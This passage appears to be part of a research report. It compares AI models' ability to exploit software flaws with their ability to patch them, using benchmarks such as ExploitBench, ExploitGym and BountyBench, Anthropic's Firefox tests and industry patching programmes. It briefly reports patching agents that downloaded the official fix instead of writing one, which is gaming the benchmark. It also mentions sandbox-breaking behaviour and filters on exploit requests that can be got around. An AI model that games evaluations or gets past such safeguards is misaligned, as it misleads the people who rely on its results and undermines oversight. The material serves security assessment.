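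In another respect, the test made attacks look harder than they were, because the model had to work almost alone. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a security researcher describes spending about 20 hours over a week steering a Claude Opus model towards an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome. The researcher stopped sessions that were going nowhere and chose a more promising flaw, but left the technical work to the model. The project cost $2,283 and produced an exploit that could start a program on the computer. The target was the copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord, whose main window had no sandbox. One success on an old browser doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that a person with the right experience could get much more from such a model than the Firefox test suggests. Ben Asher and colleagues say they measured a "capability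 floor", and they expected attackers working with models to write exploits faster than before.

The choice of target mattered at least as much. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) reports an experiment with QuickJS, a much smaller JavaScript interpreter than Firefox's. Agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw, under six combinations of protections and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six, and Opus 4.5, one of the models that failed completely on Firefox, succeeded in four. Heelan published these results in January, two months before Anthropic announced the gap, so the best models were already good at exploiting some software by then.

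But the weakness did extend beyond Firefox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's JavaScript engine and many open-source projects. For each flaw, Opus 4.6 had two hours, a description of the flaw, an input that triggered it and a target with security protections turned off. It exploited 15 of them as intended, or under 2%. Together with Heelan's result, this suggests the gap was real for a good deal of important software but much smaller for some easier targets.

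Anthropic's claim also covered fixing flaws, and the experiment produced no success rate for fixes to compare with the two successes in 350 runs. Claude wrote candidate patches to go with its reports, and Ben Asher and colleagues say the Firefox team found the patches helpful in deciding whether to trust the findings. Mozilla wrote its own fixes, however, and nobody reported how many of Claude's patches would have removed the flaw without breaking something else. The researchers had found in separate work that tools for checking patches improved the model's fixes, but they gave no success rate for that either. The Firefox experiment therefore supports Anthropic's claim about finding flaws much better than its claim about fixing them.

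### The forecast that the gap would close

Anthropic's researchers expected the gap to close because Claude's cyber skills were improving fast. Its success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench, another security benchmark, and in four months on CyberGym. Opus 4.6 was also the first model they had seen write a browser exploit with so little help. They expected further improvement as models became better at long tasks generally, which fits the five-step example. If they were right, the gap could close without anyone training a model specifically to attack software.

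They warned that once a model got past this barrier, Anthropic would have to consider new safeguards or other measures against misuse. They published the warning on 6 March 2026, about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

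## How well models have written exploits since April 2026

Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them, and a month later it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which didn't have that weakness. When Carlini and colleagues reran the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic hadn't trained the new model specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at writing patches. The gap between finding and exploiting flaws was closing, as Anthropic's researchers had forecast in March, but much more for some targets than for others.

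### The Firefox test repeated

Anthropic describes the rerun in its system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The goal and the simplified target were the same as in the original test. The researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 into 50 categories and ran the test five times for each, or 250 times in all. They told the model which category to start from, but it could then turn to other crashes, so part of the task was choosing a flaw worth developing. A run earned full marks for a working exploit and half marks for partial control of the program.

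Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of 250 runs (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29. Opus 4.6 also had 250 runs. Based on the percentages in *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the system card's charts, it wrote two exploits and gained partial control in 36 runs. Anthropic has since tested newer models and reported their scores in its September system card for Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Working exploits in 250 runs | Partial control only |
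|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2 | 36 |
| Mythos Preview | 181 | 29 |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 87 |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 5 at most |

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever crash the run had started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the share of runs that ended in a working exploit fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, although 85.2% still reached at least partial control. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably, so the gap between the models is much smaller when measured by distinct flaws than by successful runs, of which Mythos Preview had 181 and Opus 4.6 had two.

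The ability to pick the weakest point from 50 categories of crash and then exploit it in most attempts is still dangerous. It could also help a maintainer decide what to fix first. The model repeatedly identified two flaws, and removing them cut the number of working exploits by about 94%. If the newer models relied on those two flaws as well, their higher scores reflect greater reliability more than a wider range of exploits.

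*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, criticizes the whole test because the target was an engine in a container rather than Firefox, Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla had already shipped the fixes. These points are true, so the test doesn't show Mythos Preview breaking into a current browser. But they don't undermine the comparison between the models, because Opus 4.6 faced the same simplified target with the same flaws and almost always failed.

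### Crashes and takeovers in open-source projects

Anthropic also has a test in which the model must find flaws itself. Carlini and colleagues ran several models on about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing widely used software. Each model ran once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete takeover of the program's control flow (tier 5), where the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

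Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each produced between 150 and 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2, and reached tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, about twice as many as either older model, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also took control of ten separate, fully patched programs, which neither older model had done, but fewer than 2% of its crashes led to a takeover.

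The September version of the test is smaller, with about 830 entry points from 228 projects. Anthropic selected entry points where it already knew some input caused a crash, but didn't give the model that input or any other clue about the flaw.

| Model | Runs that found at least a crash | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

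These results are unusually useful for judging the capability gap because they measure finding and exploiting flaws on the same software. The three models were equally good at finding crashes, but Mythos 5.1 took control of four times as many programs as Opus 5, so the gap narrowed. It was still wide, since Mythos 5.1 found a memory error in nearly four-fifths of its runs but took control of the program in about 2%. Some of those errors may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows what share a perfect attacker could use.

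The rate of finding may also have stayed steady partly because of the test. If the last fifth of the crashes are very hard to reproduce, a better model would score only slightly higher. Other results suggest that models did keep getting better at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Anthropic that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1.

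### ExploitBench and Chrome's JavaScript engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests how far models get between a crash and a finished exploit. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for such a flaw against the version of V8 then in use, so professionals do this task for money.

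The benchmark checks 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers. At the lowest tier, the model only has to make V8 run the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain limited control over memory, and get outside the V8 sandbox, a barrier around the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects. At the top tier, it has to take control of V8 and run its own code. Automatic checks confirm each capability over several rounds with the memory rearranged, so an exploit that works by luck or relies on a fixed address gets no credit.

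V8 ran with its normal protections. For each flaw, the model received a description and the patch that fixed it, but no input that triggered the flaw. Every model had three runs at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of reasoning followed by one action, such as running a command. The table counts a flaw at a given stage if at least one of the three runs reached that stage.

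| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Outside the V8 sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
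| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Most publicly available models could trigger many of the flaws, but almost none could escape the V8 sandbox. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 flaws, gained limited control with about half of those, and escaped the sandbox with two. Mythos Preview gained limited control with 35 of the 37 it triggered, escaped with 21 of those, and ran its own code with 18. Its success rate was lowest at the escape, at 60%. The invented five-step Firefox example follows the same pattern.

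The kind of flaw mattered much more for the weaker models. They got furthest with confusions between data types in WebAssembly, the same kind of mistake that Opus 4.6 had exploited in Firefox. They gained no control from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript while a page is running. Exploiting these requires reasoning about several stages of optimisation and their timing. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds.

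Published counts of Mythos Preview's full successes vary between 18 and 21 because Lee and Brumley ran two versions of the test. In the main version, the model worked undisturbed and exploited 18 flaws. In the other, the test program sent it extra prompts, such as to continue when it stopped early, and it exploited 16. Cheng and colleagues count every flaw it exploited in either version, which gives 21. If all three counts come from the same runs, the model exploited 13 flaws in both versions, five only when left alone and three only with prompting. Chance probably explains part of the difference between the versions, because even for the 18 flaws in the main test, the model typically succeeded in two runs out of three.

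The same prompts raised the number of flaws that GPT-5.5 used to gain limited control from 13 to 22, but halved the number for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 also used one flaw to run its own code when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The software around a model therefore affects its score, but far too little to explain the difference between one flaw and 18.

The difference is also hard to explain by spending. Mythos Preview cost four times as much per run as GPT-5.5, partly because models' prices differ, but all the models had the same limit on turns, and the weaker ones often stopped making progress with many turns left. GPT-5.5 was cheaper on the one flaw that both exploited. Its successful run with Codex cost $17.80, compared with $43 for a typical Mythos Preview run.

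The main test's 123 runs, at $204 each, cost about $25,000 in total. Counting failed runs, that is roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview exploited. The cost per flaw is well below Google's $10,000 reward, although Google pays for an attack on the version in use, and the models attacked old versions. By May 2026, an attacker with access to Mythos Preview could have afforded to try many V8 flaws and discard those that didn't work.

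#### Scores since May

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, did better. FireCompass, a security company, quotes Anthropic's June ExploitBench scores as 78% for Mythos 5, 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had finished hardly any exploits, so these percentages must include credit for partial progress and can't be compared with the 18 flaws out of 41.

In September, Anthropic turned off Mythos 5.1's safeguards and gave it ten runs at each of the 41 flaws, five with prompting and five without. It wrote full exploits in 222 of the 410 runs, or 54%. With at most ten successes per flaw, it must have exploited at least 23 flaws, compared with 21 for Mythos Preview. Even if Mythos Preview had succeeded in every run on each flaw it exploited, counting prompted and unprompted runs separately, its success rate would have been only about 41%.

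The results for Google's model and the open-weight models are from May and do not cover their successors. They show that the best open-weight models available then could already trigger some V8 flaws but were far from exploiting them.

### ExploitGym and a wider range of software

ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 patched flaws on which Opus 4.6 mostly failed, covers a much wider range of software than ExploitBench, which covers one well-protected program. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and several partners developed ExploitGym. It gives the model more help than ExploitBench does. It supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and its main version turns off protections including the V8 sandbox, which stopped most models in ExploitBench. The model has two hours to run unauthorised code and use it to retrieve a secret. A second model then judges whether the first used the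 intended flaw.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, or 17%, while Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on every group of software in the test and was one of only two models that could often exploit the Linux kernel.

Both models sometimes retrieved the secret through a different flaw from the one they had been given. With those cases included, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 36 times. The lower figures, which exclude them, are better for judging whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, as an attacker needs to do after reading a security notice. The owner of an attacked machine suffers the same damage whichever flaw the attacker used, so the higher figures are closer to what matters to the owner. By either count, Mythos Preview failed on roughly three-quarters of the tasks or more, with protections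 off and a known flaw provided.

The time limit also affects these results. Lee and Brumley point out that in ExploitGym some models completed about eight times as many turns as others within the two hours, so the test partly measures how fast a company's computers respond. They also object to using a language model as the judge. In Anthropic's September tests, the judge was the same model that had taken the test, and the number of tasks fell to 869. Anthropic reported an improvement over Mythos 5 in those tests under both two-hour and six-hour limits. A percentage on ExploitGym is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time limit, the set of tasks, the protections and the rule on unintended flaws.

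### Whether the models remembered the answers

A model tested on old flaws may have seen them in its training data. Carlini and colleagues noticed that Mythos Preview referred to published explanations of how to exploit some known Linux flaws. The flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym are also public, and some have published exploits.

Memorization can't explain every result, though. The published exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee had privately discussed the approach it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information about the approach.

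SCONE-bench avoids the problem by using recent attacks. It tests models on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after 1 January 2026, the latest training-data cutoff of any model they tested. Each model had eight attempts per contract to find the flaw itself and steal the money in a simulation. Only Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

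Since Opus 4.5, the highest total revenue on SCONE-bench has doubled about every 0.7 months, but that rate is a poor guide to general skill. Most of Mythos Preview's extra revenue came from being the only model to succeed with all 12 contracts, and with so few contracts, one more success can raise the total a lot. Also, a thief attacking a smart contract doesn't have to get past a sandbox or randomised memory, as a browser attacker does. The benchmark does still show a model finding and exploiting flaws that it could not have remembered.

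### Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found two problems with comparisons that showed little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some used an earlier version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic released in April, and the UK's AI Security Institute got different results when it tested the April version. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which left little room to measure the better model's lead.

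Anthropic's own results illustrate the second problem. On 35 challenges from Cybench, an older benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each, so its score can't measure how much harder a task it could do. On CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws, it scored 83% with one attempt per task, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only at these two benchmarks would have seen a good but unremarkable improvement and missed most of the change in its ability to write exploits.

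Epoch AI combines results from several benchmarks in an index of cyber ability, the Cyber-ECI, and concludes that Mythos Preview was "a big jump" in exploiting weaknesses in code. The index can show this because it now includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so it does not independently confirm their results. Anthropic also ran its own models on both benchmarks. The ExploitBench result is still hard to dismiss, because automatic checks graded every exploit and Lee and Brumley verified the runs that Anthropic supplied.

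Progress was uneven after that jump. In its June system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 far better than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. A single new model accounted for most of the change in four months, so it is risky to predict the next change from a smooth trend.

### Targets with several layers of protection

Full control of V8 roughly amounts to control of one browser tab. To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker still has to escape the browser's process sandbox, which neither the Firefox test nor ExploitBench included.

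Mythos Preview has got through such layers at least once. According to Carlini and colleagues, it wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of the browser and the operating system. It also found and exploited a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, that gave someone with no account on a machine complete control of it. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, and found a finished exploit in the morning.

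These individual successes don't establish how often the model would succeed. Outsiders also had little means of checking them in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the documents it withheld, including two browser exploits. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April, but the hash alone isn't evidence that the exploit works.

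The model found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which let a guest machine write to the host's memory, but it could not turn this into a working exploit. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a simulated company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours to break through. It was the first leading model to succeed, but nobody was defending the network and there was little monitoring. It did not finish another simulation, of the computers that run industrial machinery. It could escape sandboxes that had known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured.

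More computing power might have changed some of those results, because the model was still improving when it reached the testers' limit. Anthropic has since grown more worried. In September it kept Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two categories of cyber risk but said the model was getting closer to the higher one, which is for models that can carry out whole operations alone and develop new methods of attack. It had not yet seen the model develop new methods.

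### Where the gap is now

The capability gap has closed in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the setting where Anthropic first measured it. Mythos 5.1 exploited the engine in 98% of runs, so attackers could no longer be expected to fail there for lack of a good enough model. The gap has narrowed in V8 with its normal protections, where the same model succeeds in about half its runs. It remains wide when a model has to search ordinary open-source software on its own. It probably also remains wide when a model faces several layers of well-maintained protection, but the evidence for that is a few successes and a few failures.

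The gap has therefore moved to harder targets. This still helps defenders somewhat, because a sandbox or an up-to-date configuration can stop an attack that begins with a flaw they haven't found. It helps people running old or poorly protected software much less. Premise 1 described the best public model in March, and it can no longer support a general claim that AI favours defence.

For most users, the main barrier to writing exploits with Claude is now a filter rather than the model's ability. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement, explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos for such work. According to Pogorelec, Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos without that approval through Claude Security,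 a service that scans code for flaws. Since September, Anthropic has let all Fable users search source code for flaws, but its filters block requests to write exploits and pass them to the older Opus 4.8. In March, Opus 4.6 could find flaws for an attacker but usually couldn't exploit them. Fable's underlying model can often do both, but Anthropic describes the filter as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get around.

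## How well models write fixes, and how defence compares with attack

Anthropic also claimed in March 2026 that Claude was better at fixing flaws than exploiting them, but the Firefox experiment gave no success rate for fixes. Other tests do, although a fix is harder to grade than an exploit. One successful run is enough to show that an exploit works, but a fix has to stop every attack that uses the flaw without breaking the rest of the program, and no test can try every input.

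### How a patching agent works

A patching agent is a language model with tools that let it read a program's code, change it and run the result. It starts from a report of a flaw, which usually includes an input that triggers the flaw.

1. The agent builds the program and runs the input to confirm that the flaw is there.
2. It traces the failure back to its cause, which may be in another part of the code. FFmpeg crashed where the decoder wrote outside its memory, but the cause was a counter with no limit.
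3. It changes the code and rebuilds the program.
4. It runs the input again to check that the flaw no longer triggers.
5. It runs the project's existing tests to see whether the change has broken anything else. If either check fails, the agent uses the error to try again.
6. It passes the patch and the test results to a person for review.

Anthropic calls passing both checks the minimum for a plausible patch and advises maintainers to review such a patch as strictly as one from any outside programmer. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide for companies that want to set up such agents, separates writing a fix from verifying it and recommends testing the fix again once it is running.

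Building the program can be a serious obstacle, because an agent that can't build it can't run either check. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, had Claude Sonnet 4.0 repair C and C++ projects with and without instructions for building and testing them. With the instructions, 92% of patches stopped the triggering input, compared with 72% without them. The instructions made little difference for projects in Go and Rust, which have standard build commands.

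### What the checks miss

A patch can block the test input without fixing the underlying flaw. Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java programs, had a flaw that let an attacker's text reach a component that evaluates text as code. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often responded by neutralising certain characters in the text. That may stop the attack in the bug report, but an attack written differently might still get through. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted version that can't run dangerous commands.

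A project's existing tests can also miss bugs that a patch introduces. In the programming language PHP, the function `range()`, which lists the values between two endpoints, used to crash when one endpoint was a number and the other an array. Le and colleagues describe a patch that rejects any pair combining a number with something else. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by reading `'0'` as a number. PHP's developers added a test for that case only when they wrote their own fix.

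Le and colleagues used such later tests to grade patches for 112 past bugs in 84 open-source projects. The models never saw the tests.

| Model | Stopped the triggering input | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 nearly always wrote a patch that stopped the triggering input, which is the usual check. But about a third of these patches failed the maintainers' new tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they hardly helped to tell good patches from bad ones.

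A secure patch can fail a new test, because maintainers also use these tests to enforce design choices that the patch may not follow. A maintainer would still have to correct such a patch before accepting it, so 60.7% is a better estimate than 90.2% of how often the model wrote a complete fix.

Some agents also found the answer instead of working it out. With web access, one agent downloaded the official fix, and another found a very similar earlier fix in the project's history. Le and colleagues prevented both in their main tests, but a benchmark that allows them will overstate a model's skill.

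### How often the patches are correct

1Password, which makes a password manager, tested how well GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could fix six recently disclosed flaws, including flaws in Linux and Chrome. Each fix needed changes in several places. Each model made 540 attempts per flaw, with hints that were sometimes wrong. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, which left 6,080 patches. Of these, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

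When all the guidance was correct, the share of clean fixes rose only to 31%, and it fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix. An attempt cost between two and three dollars on average, so cost wasn't much of an obstacle to producing patches.

The exact percentages are doubtful. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* highlights limits that the researchers reported in their full paper. The two models graded the patches themselves, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. The study also had no human baseline, so it can't show whether programmers would have done better on the same six flaws.

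GPT-5.5 did far better on PatchEval, a benchmark of real published vulnerabilities, than on 1Password's test. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, that GPT-5.5 and its successor GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of PatchEval's flaws. The flaws in 1Password's test were unusually complex, some of the hints were misleading, and a fix counted as clean only if it left other behaviour unchanged. A model's success rate therefore means little unless readers know what kind of flaws it was given and how strictly its fixes were graded. An open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fixed 80% of PatchEval's flaws, which suggests that defenders don't need vetted access to get help with ordinary repairs.

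Other studies from 2026 also found high failure rates. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities and found 24.8% fully correct. Success rates varied by type of flaw, from 0% for improper input checking to 45% for infinite loops. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws in applications built around language models. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both.

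People also write incomplete fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Most of the failure rates for AI are much higher, but the AI studies counted patches that no maintainer had reviewed, while the 2017 study counted fixes that projects had adopted.

### From the AI Cyber Challenge to company use

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, was the first large public test of automatic repair with language models. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch, without human help, flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source projects. Together the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, or about four-fifths of those they found, at an average cost of about $152 per task. No single system did as well as these combined results.

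The price of such results soon fell. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 post in which the security company RunSybil reported reproducing top results from the contest for $600, using generally available models.

Planted flaws are an easier test than real maintenance, because the organisers know each flaw and can prepare checks for it. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. According to Lbath and colleagues, agents first patched real software without human intervention that month, four months after they first found flaws in it without human intervention. They date expert-level finding to August 2025 and expert-level patching to September 2026, but think this 13-month gap is partly because people rarely report whether patches were correct.

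Their main evidence for expert-level patching is OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*, which describes an internal campaign where Codex agents wrote all the fixes and tested them against running services. People reviewed consequential changes before deployment. OpenAI later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, or about one in 190.

That is a very good result for avoiding breakage, but it is weaker evidence that the fixes removed the flaws. Teams roll back a fix when they notice a problem, and an incomplete fix may cause no visible problem until someone exploits the remaining flaw. OpenAI doesn't report what share of fixes left a flaw open, but it did find that some accepted patches had not reached all its machines.

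Anthropic's count is larger but less detailed. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched in public beta, customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The figure shows that companies can apply AI-written fixes quickly, but Anthropic doesn't report how severe the vulnerabilities were, how many proposed patches customers rejected or rewrote, or how many later failed.

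Maintainers' decisions are better evidence of quality. In June 2026, OpenAI announced Patch the Planet, a programme with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects repair flaws. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers have merged 69% of its patches. The rest aren't necessarily wrong, since maintainers may not have reviewed them yet.

### The cost of checking

In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 produced verified secure fixes for about $10 each, 47% less than Opus 5. The same run required about $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which patches were secure without reading all of them. Haynes wrote this for Endor Labs, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem, but the need for so much review also follows from the success rates. If one patch in four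 is clean, a reviewer has to read four on average to find one.

Models can do some of this checking. Lbath and colleagues report a benchmark in which a model's assessment of a fix agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases. Suppose such a model checked 100 patches, 60 of them correct, and judged 85% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. It would accept 51 good patches and six bad ones, and reject nine good ones. The share of bad patches would fall from 40% before checking to about 11% of those accepted. The 60 correct patches and the equal error rates are assumptions, but the example shows how an imperfect checker could save reviewers much of their work without replacing them.

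### The same agents on both sides

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents at finding, exploiting and patching flaws. It used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, and companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485 for each flaw. A patch passed if it stopped a prepared exploit and the system still passed its health checks and tests. Each agent had up to three attempts.

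Some agents used Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Others used simpler software that Zhang and colleagues wrote. It let the model issue commands but had no special tools for editing files. The table shows the two models they tested both ways.

| Agent | Found a flaw | Exploited a given flaw | Patched a given flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
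| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the simpler software | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 in Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 in the simpler software | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Both models were much better at patching than at exploiting when they ran in Codex, a coding tool, but slightly better at exploiting when they ran in simpler software. The gap between attack and defence therefore depended as much on the software around the model as on the model. Refusals may also have widened the gap in Codex, where o3 declined to continue 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% in the simpler software.

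The patch scores are probably too high, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a patch that stops one prepared exploit may not stop others. Le and colleagues found that about 44% of Sonnet 4.0's patches that stopped the triggering input failed the maintainers' tests. The same failure rate in Zhang and colleagues' study would reduce Claude Code's patch score from 87.5% to about 49%, below its exploit score. The two studies used different software, so this calculation only illustrates how stricter grading could reverse the result.

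In BountyBench, finding flaws was much harder than exploiting them, the opposite of what Anthropic reported for Firefox in 2026. This was partly because an agent had to write an exploit to get credit for finding a flaw. Many of the flaws were also easy to exploit once someone had pointed them out. For example, in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, any user could delete another organisation's project by logging in and sending the deletion request. The patch added one condition to a database command.

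Unlike a benchmark of separate tasks, a contest tests whether a defender can make repairs while under attack. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents. Each team had one agent defending a machine and another attacking the opponent's identical machine. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Each defender had full administrator access to its machine, and each attacker knew only its target's network address.

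| Result | Teams, out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the opponent's machine | 13 (28.3%) |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 (54.3%) |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept its services fully available | 11 (23.9%) |
| Defender also kept the attacker out throughout | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers if patching one flaw counted as success, but the two sides were close to equal once defenders also had to keep their services running. More than half of the defenders that patched a flaw failed the second requirement, sometimes because of an unrelated change. Only three of the 11 matches with a winner were decided by an attacker capturing a secret file, so service availability decided most of the rest.

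When defenders also had to keep the attacker out, the number that succeeded fell further, to seven teams, compared with 13 successful attackers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 46 teams the study could easily have missed a real one. The study used an old model, and its 15-minute limit left defenders little time to test a repair, but the result supports Lohn's point that the need for reliability slows defenders down.

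### Whether fixing has kept pace with exploiting

Whether models seem to have improved faster at exploiting flaws or at fixing them depends on the measure. Exploiting improved more when measured by successes. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6. In the tests by Le and colleagues, the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose by about two-fifths between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, but that share started at 44%, so it couldn't have risen tenfold. If failures are counted instead, fixing improved more. Failed fixes fell by 30%, compared with 16% for failed ExploitGym tasks.

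The models tested differ too. The results from Le and colleagues stop at Opus 4.7 and don't cover the models responsible for the jump in exploit ability. For Opus 4.7, the evidence fits premise 1. It fixed most of the bugs in a varied set of open-source projects by a fairly strict standard, but completed no attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine in ExploitBench. Even this compares fixing ordinary programs with attacking one of the hardest targets available.

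A fairer test would use the same flaws for fixing and exploiting. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. Researchers could ask it to fix the same 18 flaws without seeing the patches, then have people and other models attack the repaired browser. Without such a comparison, Anthropic's claim about fixing is plausible for the public models of spring 2026 but unproven for the stronger models that followed.

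## Why found flaws stay open: triage, patching and installation

Premise 3 is that defenders can turn findings into installed fixes in time. A model that writes good patches satisfies only part of this premise, because people still have to check each finding and accept, release and install each fix. The most detailed public record of how far findings get through this process comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In its first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software, where outsiders can't see what happened next. Anthropic also searched open-source projects and publishes counts for those.

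### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The first row below covers suspected flaws of every severity, and the other rows cover only those rated high or critical.

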